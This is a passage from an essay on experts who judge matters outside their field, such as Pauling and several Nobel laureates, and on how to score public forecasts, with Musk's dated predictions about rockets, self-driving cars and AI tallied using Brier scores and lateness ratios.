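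Doctors have since tested vitamin C by injection, which produces much higher levels in the blood than tablets do, and a few small trials have been encouraging. Even if larger trials confirm these results, Pauling's own evidence did not justify his confidence. His death does not show whether vitamin C works either. He developed cancer, had surgery but refused other standard treatments in favour of vitamin C, and died in 1994 at 93.

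Pauling had earlier succeeded in medicine. In 1949 he and three colleagues showed that people with sickle-cell anaemia have an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. It was the first disease traced to a faulty molecule, and he could study it with a chemist's methods. Finding out whether a treatment prolongs life requires different skills, because patients vary in ways that can make a useless treatment look effective. Pauling was too sure of his answer to that question, and his earlier success may have encouraged him.

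### Laureates with strange ideas

Pauling is one of seven science laureates whose odd beliefs Lilienfeld and colleagues describe in detail. The table lists the other six, and its last column gives a rough judgment of how far each man had moved from his prize-winning work.

| Laureate | Prize-winning work | Later claim | Distance from that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Shockley | The transistor | Differences in test scores between black and white Americans are mostly genetic | Far |
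| Brian Josephson | Superconductors | Quantum theory may help explain telepathy | Far, though he used his own theory |
| Nikolaas Tinbergen | Animal behaviour | Parents can cure autism by holding their children for long periods | Moderate |
| Kary Mullis | A method of copying DNA | HIV does not cause AIDS | Moderate; laboratories use his method to detect HIV |
| Louis Ignarro | Nitric oxide in blood vessels | A supplement that is supposed to raise nitric oxide is good for the heart | Small |
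| Luc Montagnier | The discovery of HIV | DNA from viruses and bacteria sends out electromagnetic waves in water | Small |

The cases do not all have the same cause. Ignarro had received at least $15 million from the supplement's maker by 2012, so money may explain his claims better than overconfidence does. Montagnier was still working on viruses, but he published his claim in a journal he had founded, which accepted the paper within two days. Lilienfeld and colleagues briefly list 14 other laureates, including Egas Moniz, who promoted the lobotomy, an operation that cut connections in the brains of mentally ill people. Moniz won his Nobel Prize for the lobotomy, so his is not a case of overreaching after the prize.

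A list like this can't show that winning a prize causes such errors. About 600 people had won Nobel Prizes in science by the time Lilienfeld and colleagues wrote. If three or four in every hundred scientists held equally strange beliefs, a group of 600 would include about 21 who did, as many as are on the list, even if the prize had no effect. Nobody knows the true rate among other scientists, and journalists are much less likely to report the strange beliefs of a chemist without a prize. Lilienfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether laureates are more prone to such ideas.

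The timing of laureates' strange beliefs doesn't show whether the prize caused them either. Montagnier published his paper on DNA waves a year after his prize, but Josephson's interest in mysticism began with transcendental meditation, which he took up several years before he won. A fairer test would compare laureates with scientists who were nominated repeatedly but never won. The Nobel committees release the names of nominees after 50 years, so researchers could look for strange beliefs in both groups, using the same rules and the same kinds of records. If laureates adopted more of these beliefs than the other nominees did, but only after the prize, that would be good evidence that the prize was responsible.

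The cases show that a person can reason superbly in one field and badly in another. Lilienfeld and colleagues offer several explanations. Intelligence tests measure how well people think when they try hard, while tests of bias measure how they usually think, and scores on the two are mostly unrelated. A brilliant person who feels sure of a conclusion may never examine it closely, and may be unusually good at explaining away evidence against it. Admirers who accept everything a famous scientist says could make this worse. These are reasonable guesses about laureates, but most of the research behind them was on ordinary people.

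### The case against trespassing

Ballantyne counts Pauling's campaign as epistemic trespassing, or judging matters outside one's field. He defines a field by its questions, so a field may be much narrower than a university subject. An expert has enough evidence to answer the field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts can still be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although later physicists corrected him.

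An expert judging outside their field may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. A rocket engineer trained in statistics might be able to interpret experiments on neural networks but not know which ones researchers have done. Another engineer might have read about all the experiments but be unable to tell the good ones from the bad.

Ballantyne is mainly concerned with what he calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from two or more fields. What killed the dinosaurs is a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. He thinks researchers trespass on such questions all the time without noticing, because each group sees the question as its own. His argument asks what an expert should think on realising this:

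1. A reliable answer to this question requires evidence or skills from another field.
2. I know that I don't have enough of them.
3. A judgment formed without them is therefore not reliable or responsible.
4. So I have reason to be less confident in my answer, unless I can explain why the gap does no harm in this case.

One objection is that nobody needs all the evidence. A mechanic with a good five-minute test for an engine fault can trust the result without running a second test that takes hours. Ballantyne agrees about the mechanic, but replies that trespassers differ because they have already accepted that their own field's methods are not enough. His reply is sound, but it depends mostly on that acceptance. A specialist who thinks her own methods are good enough will deny that the question is hybridized at all.

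He considers three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. This is sometimes true, as when an astronomer ignores astrologers. Jeff Hawkins comes close to this defence when he describes deep learning as elaborate pattern matching. But outsiders are poor judges of whether a field is worthless, and may dismiss it because they don't know how it works. Ballantyne and Dunning's *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* describes a survey in which people who distrusted scientists on subjects such as vaccines and climate change mostly knew little about scientific method, and thought scientists were free to say whatever they liked.

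The trespasser may instead claim to have conclusive evidence already. Ballantyne answers that if the question were settled, specialists would probably have stopped arguing about it. Anyone who believes they have settled it should be able to explain why the specialists have not noticed.

He expects most trespassers to say that their skills transfer. In one experiment he describes, boys shot at an underwater target, which appeared to be in the wrong place because water bends light. Boys who had learned why this happens adjusted faster when the researchers changed the depth. In another study, historians and high school students assessed conflicting accounts of a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still did better than the students. Skills can evidently transfer when the underlying problem is the same, but people also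 apply them to problems they don't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

Ballantyne gives two reasons why trespassers can seldom rely on this defence. They have no track record in the new field to show that their skills work there, just as a classical pianist who claims to play jazz hasn't shown that he can until he plays some. They also lack background knowledge, so even good habits are hard to apply. An engineer may know that she should always consider other explanations for a result, but she can't think of the likely ones until she knows the field. Even if all her skills transferred, she would still lack the field's evidence.

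Ballantyne advises experts either to learn the other field properly or to stop holding confident opinions on its questions. They may still investigate those questions, or make conditional claims such as "if the biologists are right about this, then that follows". They can also work with people from the other field, which Ballantyne compares to a right of way across someone's land. For example, the physicist Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate, worked with his son Walter, a geologist, and two nuclear chemists. In 1980 they proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, after finding unusual amounts of the metal iridium in rock of the right age. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea for years, but most specialists now accept that an asteroid was at least the main cause.

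Working with a specialist does not guarantee that an expert will judge well outside their own field. Linus Pauling worked with a cancer surgeon, Ewan Cameron, but Cameron already believed in the vitamin C treatment they studied. Collaboration helps only if the specialist is willing to disagree and represents what others in the field think, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether that is so.

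### Neighbours, outsiders and squatters

Ballantyne treats any judgment outside an expert's field as suspect until the expert can justify it. One objection is that fields overlap more than he suggests. For example, a blood specialist in charge of a patient's care may reject a cancer specialist's advice to attempt a transplant because she knows the patient is too malnourished to survive it. It isn't wrong for her to overrule an expert in another field, because her training covers enough of the cancer specialist's work for her to see why the advice doesn't fit this patient.

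On this view, an expert's authority extends as far as the two fields overlap. A hospital's lawyer can speak with authority about the legal definition of brain death, but not about how to set a ventilator. The same test applies to technology leaders. Someone who has built large factories can reasonably tell an AI researcher that a new data centre won't have power by March, but that experience doesn't give her the authority to say that the model trained there will be able to reason like a scientist. The test is more useful than a general warning against judging outside one's field, but it is hard to apply in the cases that matter most, because people who overclaim are likely to think the overlap is larger than it is.

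In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who decides where the boundaries between fields are. Ballantyne's examples include Richard Dawkins, a biologist who writes about religion. Smith points out that Dawkins had made religion his main subject for at least a decade, and doubts that philosophers own it any more than priests or sociologists do. He argues that experts usually get their status from one another, so a group can hold on to a subject without knowing much about it. He calls this "epistemic squatting" and cites string theorists who promised tests that never came and a school of economists who went on praising one another's unrealistic models.

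Smith also thinks Ballantyne ignores the benefits outsiders bring. The mathematician John von Neumann contributed to economics, and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued early in the COVID-19 pandemic that people should wear masks, while health authorities were advising against it. In a study by the business professors Marion Poetz, Nikolaus Franke and Martin Schreier, hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make safety gear more comfortable, so that people would wear it. Each group came up with more novel ideas for the other groups' equipment than for its own.

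The study is good evidence that outsiders help people think of new solutions, but a new idea may still be a bad one. Ballantyne objects only to outsiders who are confident that they are right, not to those who suggest ideas. Some of Smith's examples also involve more inside knowledge than he implies. He mentions the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman showed that a rubber seal lost its springiness in iced water, but engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had warned about the seals the night before the launch. Smith also cites AlphaFold, but a theoretical chemist led that project.

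Smith is more persuasive about squatting. If only a field's own members may criticise it, nobody can expose an error they all share. AI researchers should recognise this danger, because for many years most of them considered neural networks a dead end. But his argument only supports letting outsiders speak and then examining their evidence, not believing an outsider who has yet to produce any.

### Saying so when it is not expert testimony

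Another philosopher, Gerken (2023), in *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration*, studies what happens when an expert makes claims in another expert's field. In earlier work, quoted in Satta's *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022), Gerken proposed that the speaker should make clear that such a claim isn't expert testimony if listeners are likely to take it for that, or could reasonably do so. Satta thinks an expert witness in court should not make such claims at all, even with a warning.

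The rule suits technology leaders better than an outright ban. They have a right to discuss AI, and their companies' plans make their views worth knowing. A founder could say, "I have never trained a model myself, and I am repeating what my researchers tell me." From this brief statement, the listener knows whose judgment to assess. John Carmack did something similar when he said he was not an expert in machine learning and would probably fail.

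People can follow the rule only if they know they have left their field, and the research on overclaiming suggests that those who most need to give the warning are the least likely to know they have. A warning may also have little effect. The Greek influencers who spoke about vaccines changed people's minds even though their audience found them less credible than scientists, and people who share a ten-second clip of an interview may cut the warning.

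### Questions about AI that belong to no single field

Machine-learning researchers are usually the right people to ask technical questions about AI, such as why a model gives false answers. But almost all the public questions about AI are hybridized, meaning that answering them takes expertise from more than one field. Many people overlook this when they assume that if a rocket builder is not the right person to ask about the future of AI, a machine-learning researcher must be.

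| Question | What machine-learning researchers know best | What else an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI be able to do most office work? | How fast models are improving, and at what | Knowledge of chip supply, electricity and investment, and skill at forecasting |
| Which jobs will disappear? | Which tasks a model can do | Labour economics, employment law and knowledge of the jobs themselves |
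| Could AI cause a catastrophe? | How models fail, and how well safeguards work | Knowledge of weapons, computer security and how governments behave in a crisis |

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize in Physics, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because he thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Programs came to match radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting particular diseases on X-rays. But radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals need someone who is legally responsible for the result. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton was an expert on neural networks, but his prediction also depended on what radiologists do and what hospitals need from them.

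Researchers as a group have had trouble with such questions too. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The forecasts are old now, but the gap between them shows that years of work on AI had not given these researchers a settled view of its effect on jobs.

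Expertise in one field may contribute little to the whole answer. Suppose AI will take over most bookkeeping by 2030 only if models can do the work, employers adopt them and the law allows it. A listener puts the chance of the first at 70%, and the chance of each of the others at 50%, provided the earlier conditions are met. The chance of all three is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 17.5%. If a machine-learning researcher persuades the listener that the first is 95% likely, the chance of all three rises to only about 24%.

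A founder from another industry may know more than the researcher about one of the other conditions. Someone who has automated a factory has seen how long employers take to change the way they work, and a chipmaker knows how many processors the industry can produce next year. A listener can combine the founder's and the researcher's answers if each addresses only the conditions they know about. But if either gives a single confident date for the whole forecast, the listener can't tell which part is based on knowledge.

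By Ballantyne's standard, nearly everyone who answers these questions confidently is trespassing, including most of the researchers. Since that applies to all sides, a listener can't use the standard to choose which of them to believe, and governments and employers have to decide before anyone has mastered every relevant field. It helps to divide a question into parts and to make conditional claims, such as "if models can do a bookkeeper's work by 2028, small firms will be the first to use them".

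But Ballantyne warns that the parts may be hybridized too. For example, it may take both a machine-learning researcher and a bookkeeper to judge whether a model can do a bookkeeper's work, even though the question sounds purely technical. The researcher can measure how often the model's figures match the right ones, but may need the bookkeeper to say which figures are right and which mistakes would ruin a client.

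## Scoring a leader's public predictions

A listener who can't judge a founder's reasoning about neural networks can still check whether the founder's earlier dated forecasts came true, which is why Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. But a few remembered successes or failures don't make a track record, because they don't show how often the founder is right. Musk's admirers remember that SpaceX landed its rockets, and his critics remember the million robotaxis he promised for 2020.

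### From remarks to a record

The scorer first picks one kind of claim, such as dates for the arrival of self-driving cars, and searches for every claim of that kind the leader has made. The scorer then writes down what would make each claim true before looking up what happened. Suppose a chief executive promised "a driverless service next year" and the company opened a service on time, but with an employee in each car. A scorer who defines "driverless" only after learning this will be tempted to choose a definition based on whether they like the executive.

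A scorer also needs a rule for repeated claims. Musk has promised self-driving cars almost every year for a decade. Counting every repetition makes one error look like many, while counting only the first hides that he kept making it. Elonalysis' *Methodology* describes an automated tracker of Musk's claims that links restated claims to earlier ones. A reasonable compromise is to count a claim again only when it comes with a new deadline.

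The results then need a comparison, because a hit rate depends on how hard the predictions were. In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and Travis M. give the example of an archer who hits 16% of the time, which would be terrible against a large target ten feet away but might be superb against distant drones from the back of a galloping horse. A simple baseline, such as "nothing ambitious happens by its deadline", gives some idea of how hard the predictions were. Other people's forecasts of the same events are a better comparison. *Elon Musk*, a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, puts his predictions next to the site's community forecasts for this purpose.

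### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time, and the things they call 50% likely happen half the time. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures calibration and accuracy together:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of predictions, *p* is the probability the forecaster stated, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

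Suppose a founder makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and three come true. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each failure adds 0.9², or 0.81. The total is 5.7, which averages to a score of 0.57 over the ten predictions. If the founder had said 30% each time, each success would have added 0.49 and each failure 0.09, for a better score of 0.21. Stating the lower confidence would have misled listeners much less, even though the founder knew no more about rockets or AI.

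Good calibration alone is not very useful, since the founder who says 30% every time doesn't identify which three of the ten predictions will come true. A founder who said 80% for those three and 10% for the other seven would score about 0.02.

Few leaders state probabilities, so a scorer usually has to guess them from words such as "probably". Musk, however, wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for a date by which his prediction has a 50% chance of coming true. Greenberg and Travis M. found 43 of his predictions whose deadlines had passed, and only seven, or 16%, had come true on time. If each had a 50% chance and the outcomes were independent, a result this bad would occur about once in 220,000 tries. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the result even though the outcomes aren't independent, since 17 of the predictions concern Tesla or cars.

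The Brier score is less revealing here because a prediction made at 50% confidence scores 0.25 whether or not it comes true. Musk would therefore score 0.25 by his own account of his confidence, but 0.68 if he was really 90% confident each time. Someone who answered "no" to all 43 would have scored 0.16, better than Musk on either assumption. Tangermann reports in *Elon Musk Haters Have Found a Hilariously Easy Way to Make Money* that people on betting sites have profited by following much the same rule. They could do so only because other bettors still took his deadlines too seriously.

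### Measuring lateness

The Brier score is the same for a rocket that flies a month late and one that never flies. A lateness ratio distinguishes them by dividing the actual time by the promised time, both counted from the day of the promise. A car promised in two years and delivered in three has a ratio of 1.5.

The two measures can rank people in opposite orders. Suppose Ann and Bob each promise, with 90% confidence, to deliver ten products within a year. Ann delivers all ten a month late. Bob delivers five on time and the other five after five years.

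| | Brier score | Average lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.81 | 1.1 |
| Bob | 0.41 | 3.0 |

Bob has the better Brier score, but most customers would rather deal with Ann.

A ratio can mislead when the promised wait was very short or very long. New Space Economy (2026), a trade site that has compared SpaceX's announced dates with the actual ones, gives the chatbot Grok 3 a ratio of 2.2 for arriving two months late. SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule has a ratio of 2.0, although it carried its first astronauts 35 months late. A scorer should therefore also report the delay in months.

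A prediction that hasn't come true has no final ratio of elapsed time to predicted time. Musk said in 2016 that people would land on Mars in 2024, and the ratio for that prediction has already reached about 1.3 and is still growing. Leaving out such predictions discards the worst cases and makes a forecaster look better.

### Rockets

New Space Economy's figures for SpaceX's rockets and spacecraft include these:

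| Milestone | Target | Actual date | Months late | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Falcon 1 launch | Mid-2004 | March 2006 | 21 | 4.5 |
| First Falcon 9 launch | Early 2007 | June 2010 | 38 | 3.2 |
| First Falcon Heavy launch | 2013 | February 2018 | 55 | 3.1 |
| First reuse of a booster | About 2016 | March 2017 | 9 | 2.4 |
| First crew on Dragon | 2017 | May 2020 | 35 | 2.0 |
| Catching a booster at the launch tower | About 2022 | October 2024 | 33 | 3.8 |

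New Space Economy counts eight flight projects as complete, and their median ratio is 2.75. One of the eight is Starship's first orbital flight, which it dates to April 2023. That date favors SpaceX, because the rocket exploded about four minutes after launch.

Four of the eight dates came from Musk personally and four from official announcements, and the median ratios are almost equal, at 2.74 and 2.80. New Space Economy concludes that new space hardware runs late whoever announces it, but eight projects is a very small sample, and Musk also ran the company behind most of the official dates. Boeing is a better comparison, because in 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts, with the same goal of flying by 2017. Boeing's capsule first carried a crew in June 2024, a ratio of about 3.5. SpaceX also missed the date badly, but it did much better than Boeing.

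New Space Economy lists uncrewed Mars missions that Musk promised for 2018, 2022, 2024 and 2026. SpaceX cancelled or replaced the first three and can no longer meet the 2026 date. All the abandoned targets on the list are Musk's own forecasts about Mars. One forecast from 2011 is still open. According to NDTV, Musk said then that the journey to Mars was about ten years away, or 15 to 20 in the worst case, which would be as late as 2031.

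### Self-driving cars

Musk has put dates on self-driving since 2013. The table gives a selection, including some that he got right.

| Forecast made | What Musk forecast | Deadline | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | A car whose owner can sleep until it arrives | 2023 | Missed |
| October 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | 2018 | Missed |
| February 2019 | "Feature complete" self-driving | End of 2019 | Missed |
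| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed; Texas had registered about 2,000 |
| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised taxi service in Austin | June 2025 | Opened on time, with an employee in each car |
| June 2025 | A new car that drives itself to its buyer | 28 June 2025 | True |
| July 2025 | Taxis for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving themselves | Second half of 2026 | Open |
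| January 2026 | Driverless cars in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 | Open |

The last two predictions do not expire until 31 December, but both will almost certainly fail because Tesla's driverless taxis operate in only eight metropolitan areas in two states.

Some of these forecasts are hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that he chooses dates he has an even chance of meeting. In February 2019 he said he was certain of his forecast and called it "not a question mark". In July 2023 he conceded that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again, which better fits a 50% forecast.

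Elon Musk's earliest long-range forecast for self-driving cars was also one of his best. In October 2014 he allowed about nine years. Tesla first carried passengers with no employee in the car in January 2026, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was about 1.2. In April 2019 he allowed at most 20 months, which makes the ratio about 4 for the same event. Both ratios understate his error, because he had predicted cars that could drive far more widely and, in 2019, a million of them. Even so, his record would be much better if he had kept to his first date.

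Other companies also missed their dates. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in cities in 2019, began charging for rides in 2022 and gave up two years later. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for 2021 and never delivered it. Anyone using the whole industry's record as a baseline would have doubted nearly all these dates, whoever gave them.

### Artificial intelligence

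Musk's AI forecasts are harder to score because few have come due and their wording varies. He made one in an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes his guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes a looser answer from the same conversation, that AI smarter than the smartest human was "probably next year, within two years". The forecast's score could therefore depend on which quote is used.

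| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, "within two years" | April 2026, or the end of 2026 on a loose reading | Missed on the strict reading; otherwise open |
| January 2026 | AI "could be smarter than any individual human this year" | End of 2026 | Open |
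| July 2026 | AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" | About mid-2031 | Open |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI for anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | AI will "beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Open |

The first forecast failed on any ordinary reading. At the end of 2025, AI systems could beat nearly everyone at competition mathematics, but on long, routine jobs they still made mistakes that a competent office worker would have avoided. When Musk made the forecast, Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and another entrepreneur offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk never replied to Marcus's offer.

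The January 2026 wording comes from Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026), a report on Musk's talk at Davos. The forecast is almost impossible to score because "could" allows for either outcome.

Musk had earlier expected AI to overtake any single person by 2025, but his July forecast is about a different event. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of his interview with The Economist, he guesses that AI may exceed the *sum* of human intelligence in around five years. Nobody knows how to measure whether AI has outdone eight billion people together. Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, leaves "the sum of" out of the headline, so a reader might wrongly think Musk had become more cautious.

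He had also said in April 2024 that AI would probably exceed all humans in five years, and in January 2026 that it might do so within five. The predicted date moved from 2029 to 2031, about as much time as had passed between the two statements.

The August forecast, as Marcus quotes it, covers "anything digital" and excludes only work that involves "shaping atoms". The Free Press Journal lists legal work and accounting among the occupations this would cover, but it took the list from a summary circulating on X. In September, Musk forecast that AI would "beat all fields by the end of next year or maybe 2028". He was replying to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had argued that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science. Mehta (2026) points out in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* that Musk didn't explain what beating a field means.

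Mehta describes Musk's dates for AI as moving steadily closer, whereas Marcus accuses him of quietly pushing them back. They describe different periods. In 2017 Musk expected AI to outperform people at everything in about 2030 to 2040, and by 2024 he expected a similar milestone in 2025. He has since moved that date back by two or three years.

The August forecast would be fairly easy to settle if people agreed on a test now. They could choose 50 kinds of paid digital work, from editing a film to preparing a company's accounts, and ask specialists to compare AI's work with that of leading professionals without knowing which was which. Taken literally, "anything" means AI would have to win all 50. If it won 45, Musk would be wrong by his own wording but much closer to the truth than someone who had predicted five.

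Several older forecasts are also open or too vague to score. According to Fortune (2022), Musk said in 2014 that humanity had five to ten years before something dangerous happened with AI, but "something dangerous" could mean a fatal accident or a war. In 2022 he expected AI as flexible as a human mind by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus bet against that date, which is three years away, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022).

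*Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) reports a still-open forecast that combines rockets and AI. Musk expects it to come true within five years, or by early 2031. SpaceX has since told investors that it plans to start launching AI satellites "as early as 2028". If that takes 2.75 times as long as announced, like its typical rocket project, the first satellites will go up in late 2030, only months before AI capacity in orbit is supposed to exceed capacity on Earth. SpaceX may be quicker this time, because it already builds satellites by the thousand.

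### Why published tallies disagree

In June 2026 The New York Times published the largest count of Musk's promises, based on more than 69,000 posts and public comments. According to NDTV, the Times found 602 business goals with deadlines. Musk met about 19% on time and was late or failed on 35%. Another 33% were too vague to check or had no public outcome, and 13% were not yet due. The Daily Beast summarised this as fewer than one in five delivered as promised. Of the goals that had come due and could be checked, he met about 35% on time (19 of every 54).

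MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, a self-described satirical website, gives Musk 24% for accuracy, although only eight of the 73 predictions it has settled (11%) came true on time. The rest of the score comes from half credit for 14 predictions that came true late and five that came partly true.

| Tally | Claims | Published figure | On time, as a share of settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|
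| New York Times | 602 | 19% | 35% |
| Greenberg and Travis M. | 43 | 16% | 16% |
| MuskOmeter | 94 | 24% | 11% |

Scoring every tally by the same rule therefore nearly reverses the order of the published figures. The remaining differences probably reflect which claims each tally includes. Greenberg and Travis M. left out anything Musk could easily make true himself, while a count of all business goals likely includes many small ones.

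The choice of claims also affects comparisons between fields. Greenberg and Travis M. found that two of ten predictions about SpaceX came true on time, as did two of 17 about Tesla or cars, but the only one about AI did not. These samples are too small to show that he is better at forecasting rockets. The New York Times found about 150 goals for SpaceX, and The Daily Beast reports that 32% of them came true within a year of the target, while 19% were later than that or never happened. That looks far better than the typical delay of almost three years that New Space Economy gives for new vehicles, presumably because most of the 150 goals were more modest than a new rocket.

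Anyone scoring predictions can reasonably give half marks for a forecast that was nearly right, but should also publish the score without them. The State of AI Report, an annual review whose authors grade their own predictions, does this and explains every grade. Its 2026 grades were two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which is 20% without half marks and 45% with them. The authors still have an incentive to grade themselves generously, and one of their forecasts for the coming year reads only "AGI 2027", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

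Other informal lists weren't designed to be fair samples. Gizmodo collected Musk's worst predictions without indicating how many better ones it left out. Someone who wanted to flatter him could instead cite Tesla's 2012 stock plan, which set 20 milestones to reach by 2022. He had reached 12 by April 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Greenberg and Travis M. acknowledge that their search may have missed successes, because journalists may be keener to report his failures.

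Trackers can also change a forecast by rewording it. MuskOmeter records Musk as saying in January 2026 that AI "will be" smarter than any individual by the end of the year, but Firstpost quotes him as saying "could be". If no such AI exists by then, MuskOmeter will record a failed prediction, though Musk may have said only that it was possible.

The New York Times also found that Musk's success rate has fallen, from nearly three-quarters of the goals he announced in 2015 to fewer than half of those from 2020. FlowingData (2026), a site about statistical graphics, notes that he now announces more goals, while the number he achieves each year has changed little over the past five years. His success rate may therefore have fallen because he announces more goals, rather than because he achieves fewer.

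### Hinton and the radiologists

The same rules apply to specialists. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

Hinton's remark combined a forecast about machines with advice about jobs. The five-year forecast was wrong, because in 2021 no program could replace a radiologist at reading the full range of scans in an ordinary hospital. He had called the outcome "completely obvious". If that means a 95% probability, the forecast scores 0.90, close to the worst possible score for a single prediction.

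Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast, because hospitals that followed it would have added to a severe shortage. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, about 55% more than in 2016, and radiologists' average pay in the United States had risen by almost half in ten years. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was right about the direction but wrong about the timing. That is a fair description of his error, but he narrowed the forecast afterwards, so the narrower version can't improve his score for 2016.

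### Sceptics who underestimated AI

Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that happens scores 0.98, as badly as someone who gives a 99% chance to an event that doesn't. Several well-known sceptics have made this kind of error about AI.

In January 2022 Yann LeCun argued that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. LeCun knew far more about neural networks than Musk did, and his point about the limits of text was serious, but his example soon failed. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

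The roboticist Rodney Brooks is a more careful forecaster. In 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them in public every January since. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks's date was at least eight years too late and Musk's was several years too early, but Brooks was right to doubt most of the industry's dates.

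By January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan had won more than 20 public bets and lost none. That month he bet that no AI would earn A grades on five out of six of his exams before 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of them. Two months later its successor, GPT-4, got an A on the same exam, and Caplan said he expected to lose the bet.

Marcus deserves credit for betting against Musk's forecast for 2025, but he has done less well at recognising progress. At the end of 2024 he set ten challenges that he thought AI would struggle to meet by the end of 2027, and on 2 September 2026 he wrote that the number solved was still "approximately zero". One challenge was to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI agents did this in the autumn of 2026 for some of the longest proofs in mathematics. Marcus could reply that he had asked for *arbitrary* proofs,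 so a few successes don't show that the challenge has been met. Even so, "approximately zero" was a poor guide to the following three months. The challenges remain open for another year.

### Fame, accuracy and a change of subject

The best evidence on whether famous people predict well is a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which prominent experts forecast worse than less famous ones. From the 1980s to 2003, he collected about 82,000 probability estimates of future events from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were little better than chance and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends.

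Tetlock found that the experts journalists consulted most tended to be more overconfident. Fame may not have caused their poor results. He also found that people who explained everything with one big idea forecast worse than people who drew on many, and those with one big idea make livelier television guests. His experts were political commentators, not engineers, and few of them could influence the events they predicted. The finding is a reason not to give forecasters extra credit for fame, but it can't show that any particular famous forecaster is wrong.

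Tetlock also compared experts' forecasts inside and outside their specialisms, and found that they did about equally well on both. This gives only limited support for trusting a rocket builder's forecasts about AI. The results were similar partly because the specialists did so poorly in their own fields, and an economist who follows the news already knows a good deal about foreign politics.

In his later work, a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, the volunteers who did best in one year usually did well in the next, with a correlation of about 0.65, even though the questions ranged from elections to oil prices. Some habits evidently help with many subjects, such as starting from how often similar things have happened and changing one's mind in small steps. Forecasters with those habits still underestimated AI. In 2022 a panel of such "superforecasters" gave AI about a 2% chance of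 winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Caplan also underestimated AI, after winning all his earlier bets.

Being a good forecaster in one field is therefore modest evidence of being good in another. Bias may carry over more reliably than accuracy. Musk has been too optimistic about rockets and cars, so it is reasonable to expect him to be too optimistic about AI. If what he forecast in August took 2.75 times as long as he said, AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level in the spring of 2030. That date deserves little confidence, because the ratio comes from building rockets, and people who assumed that AI would progress slowly have often been wrong too. But it is a better starting point than accepting the end of 2027 or assuming that he must be altogether wrong because he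 is usually late.

### Promises meant to motivate

Musk's defenders argue that he sets dates more to speed up work than to predict when it will finish. A manager who expects a rocket to take three years may announce two, because engineers use all the time they have. The team might then miss the date but still finish sooner than it otherwise would have. SpaceX's results against Boeing fit this account, but they would also fit SpaceX having better engineers.

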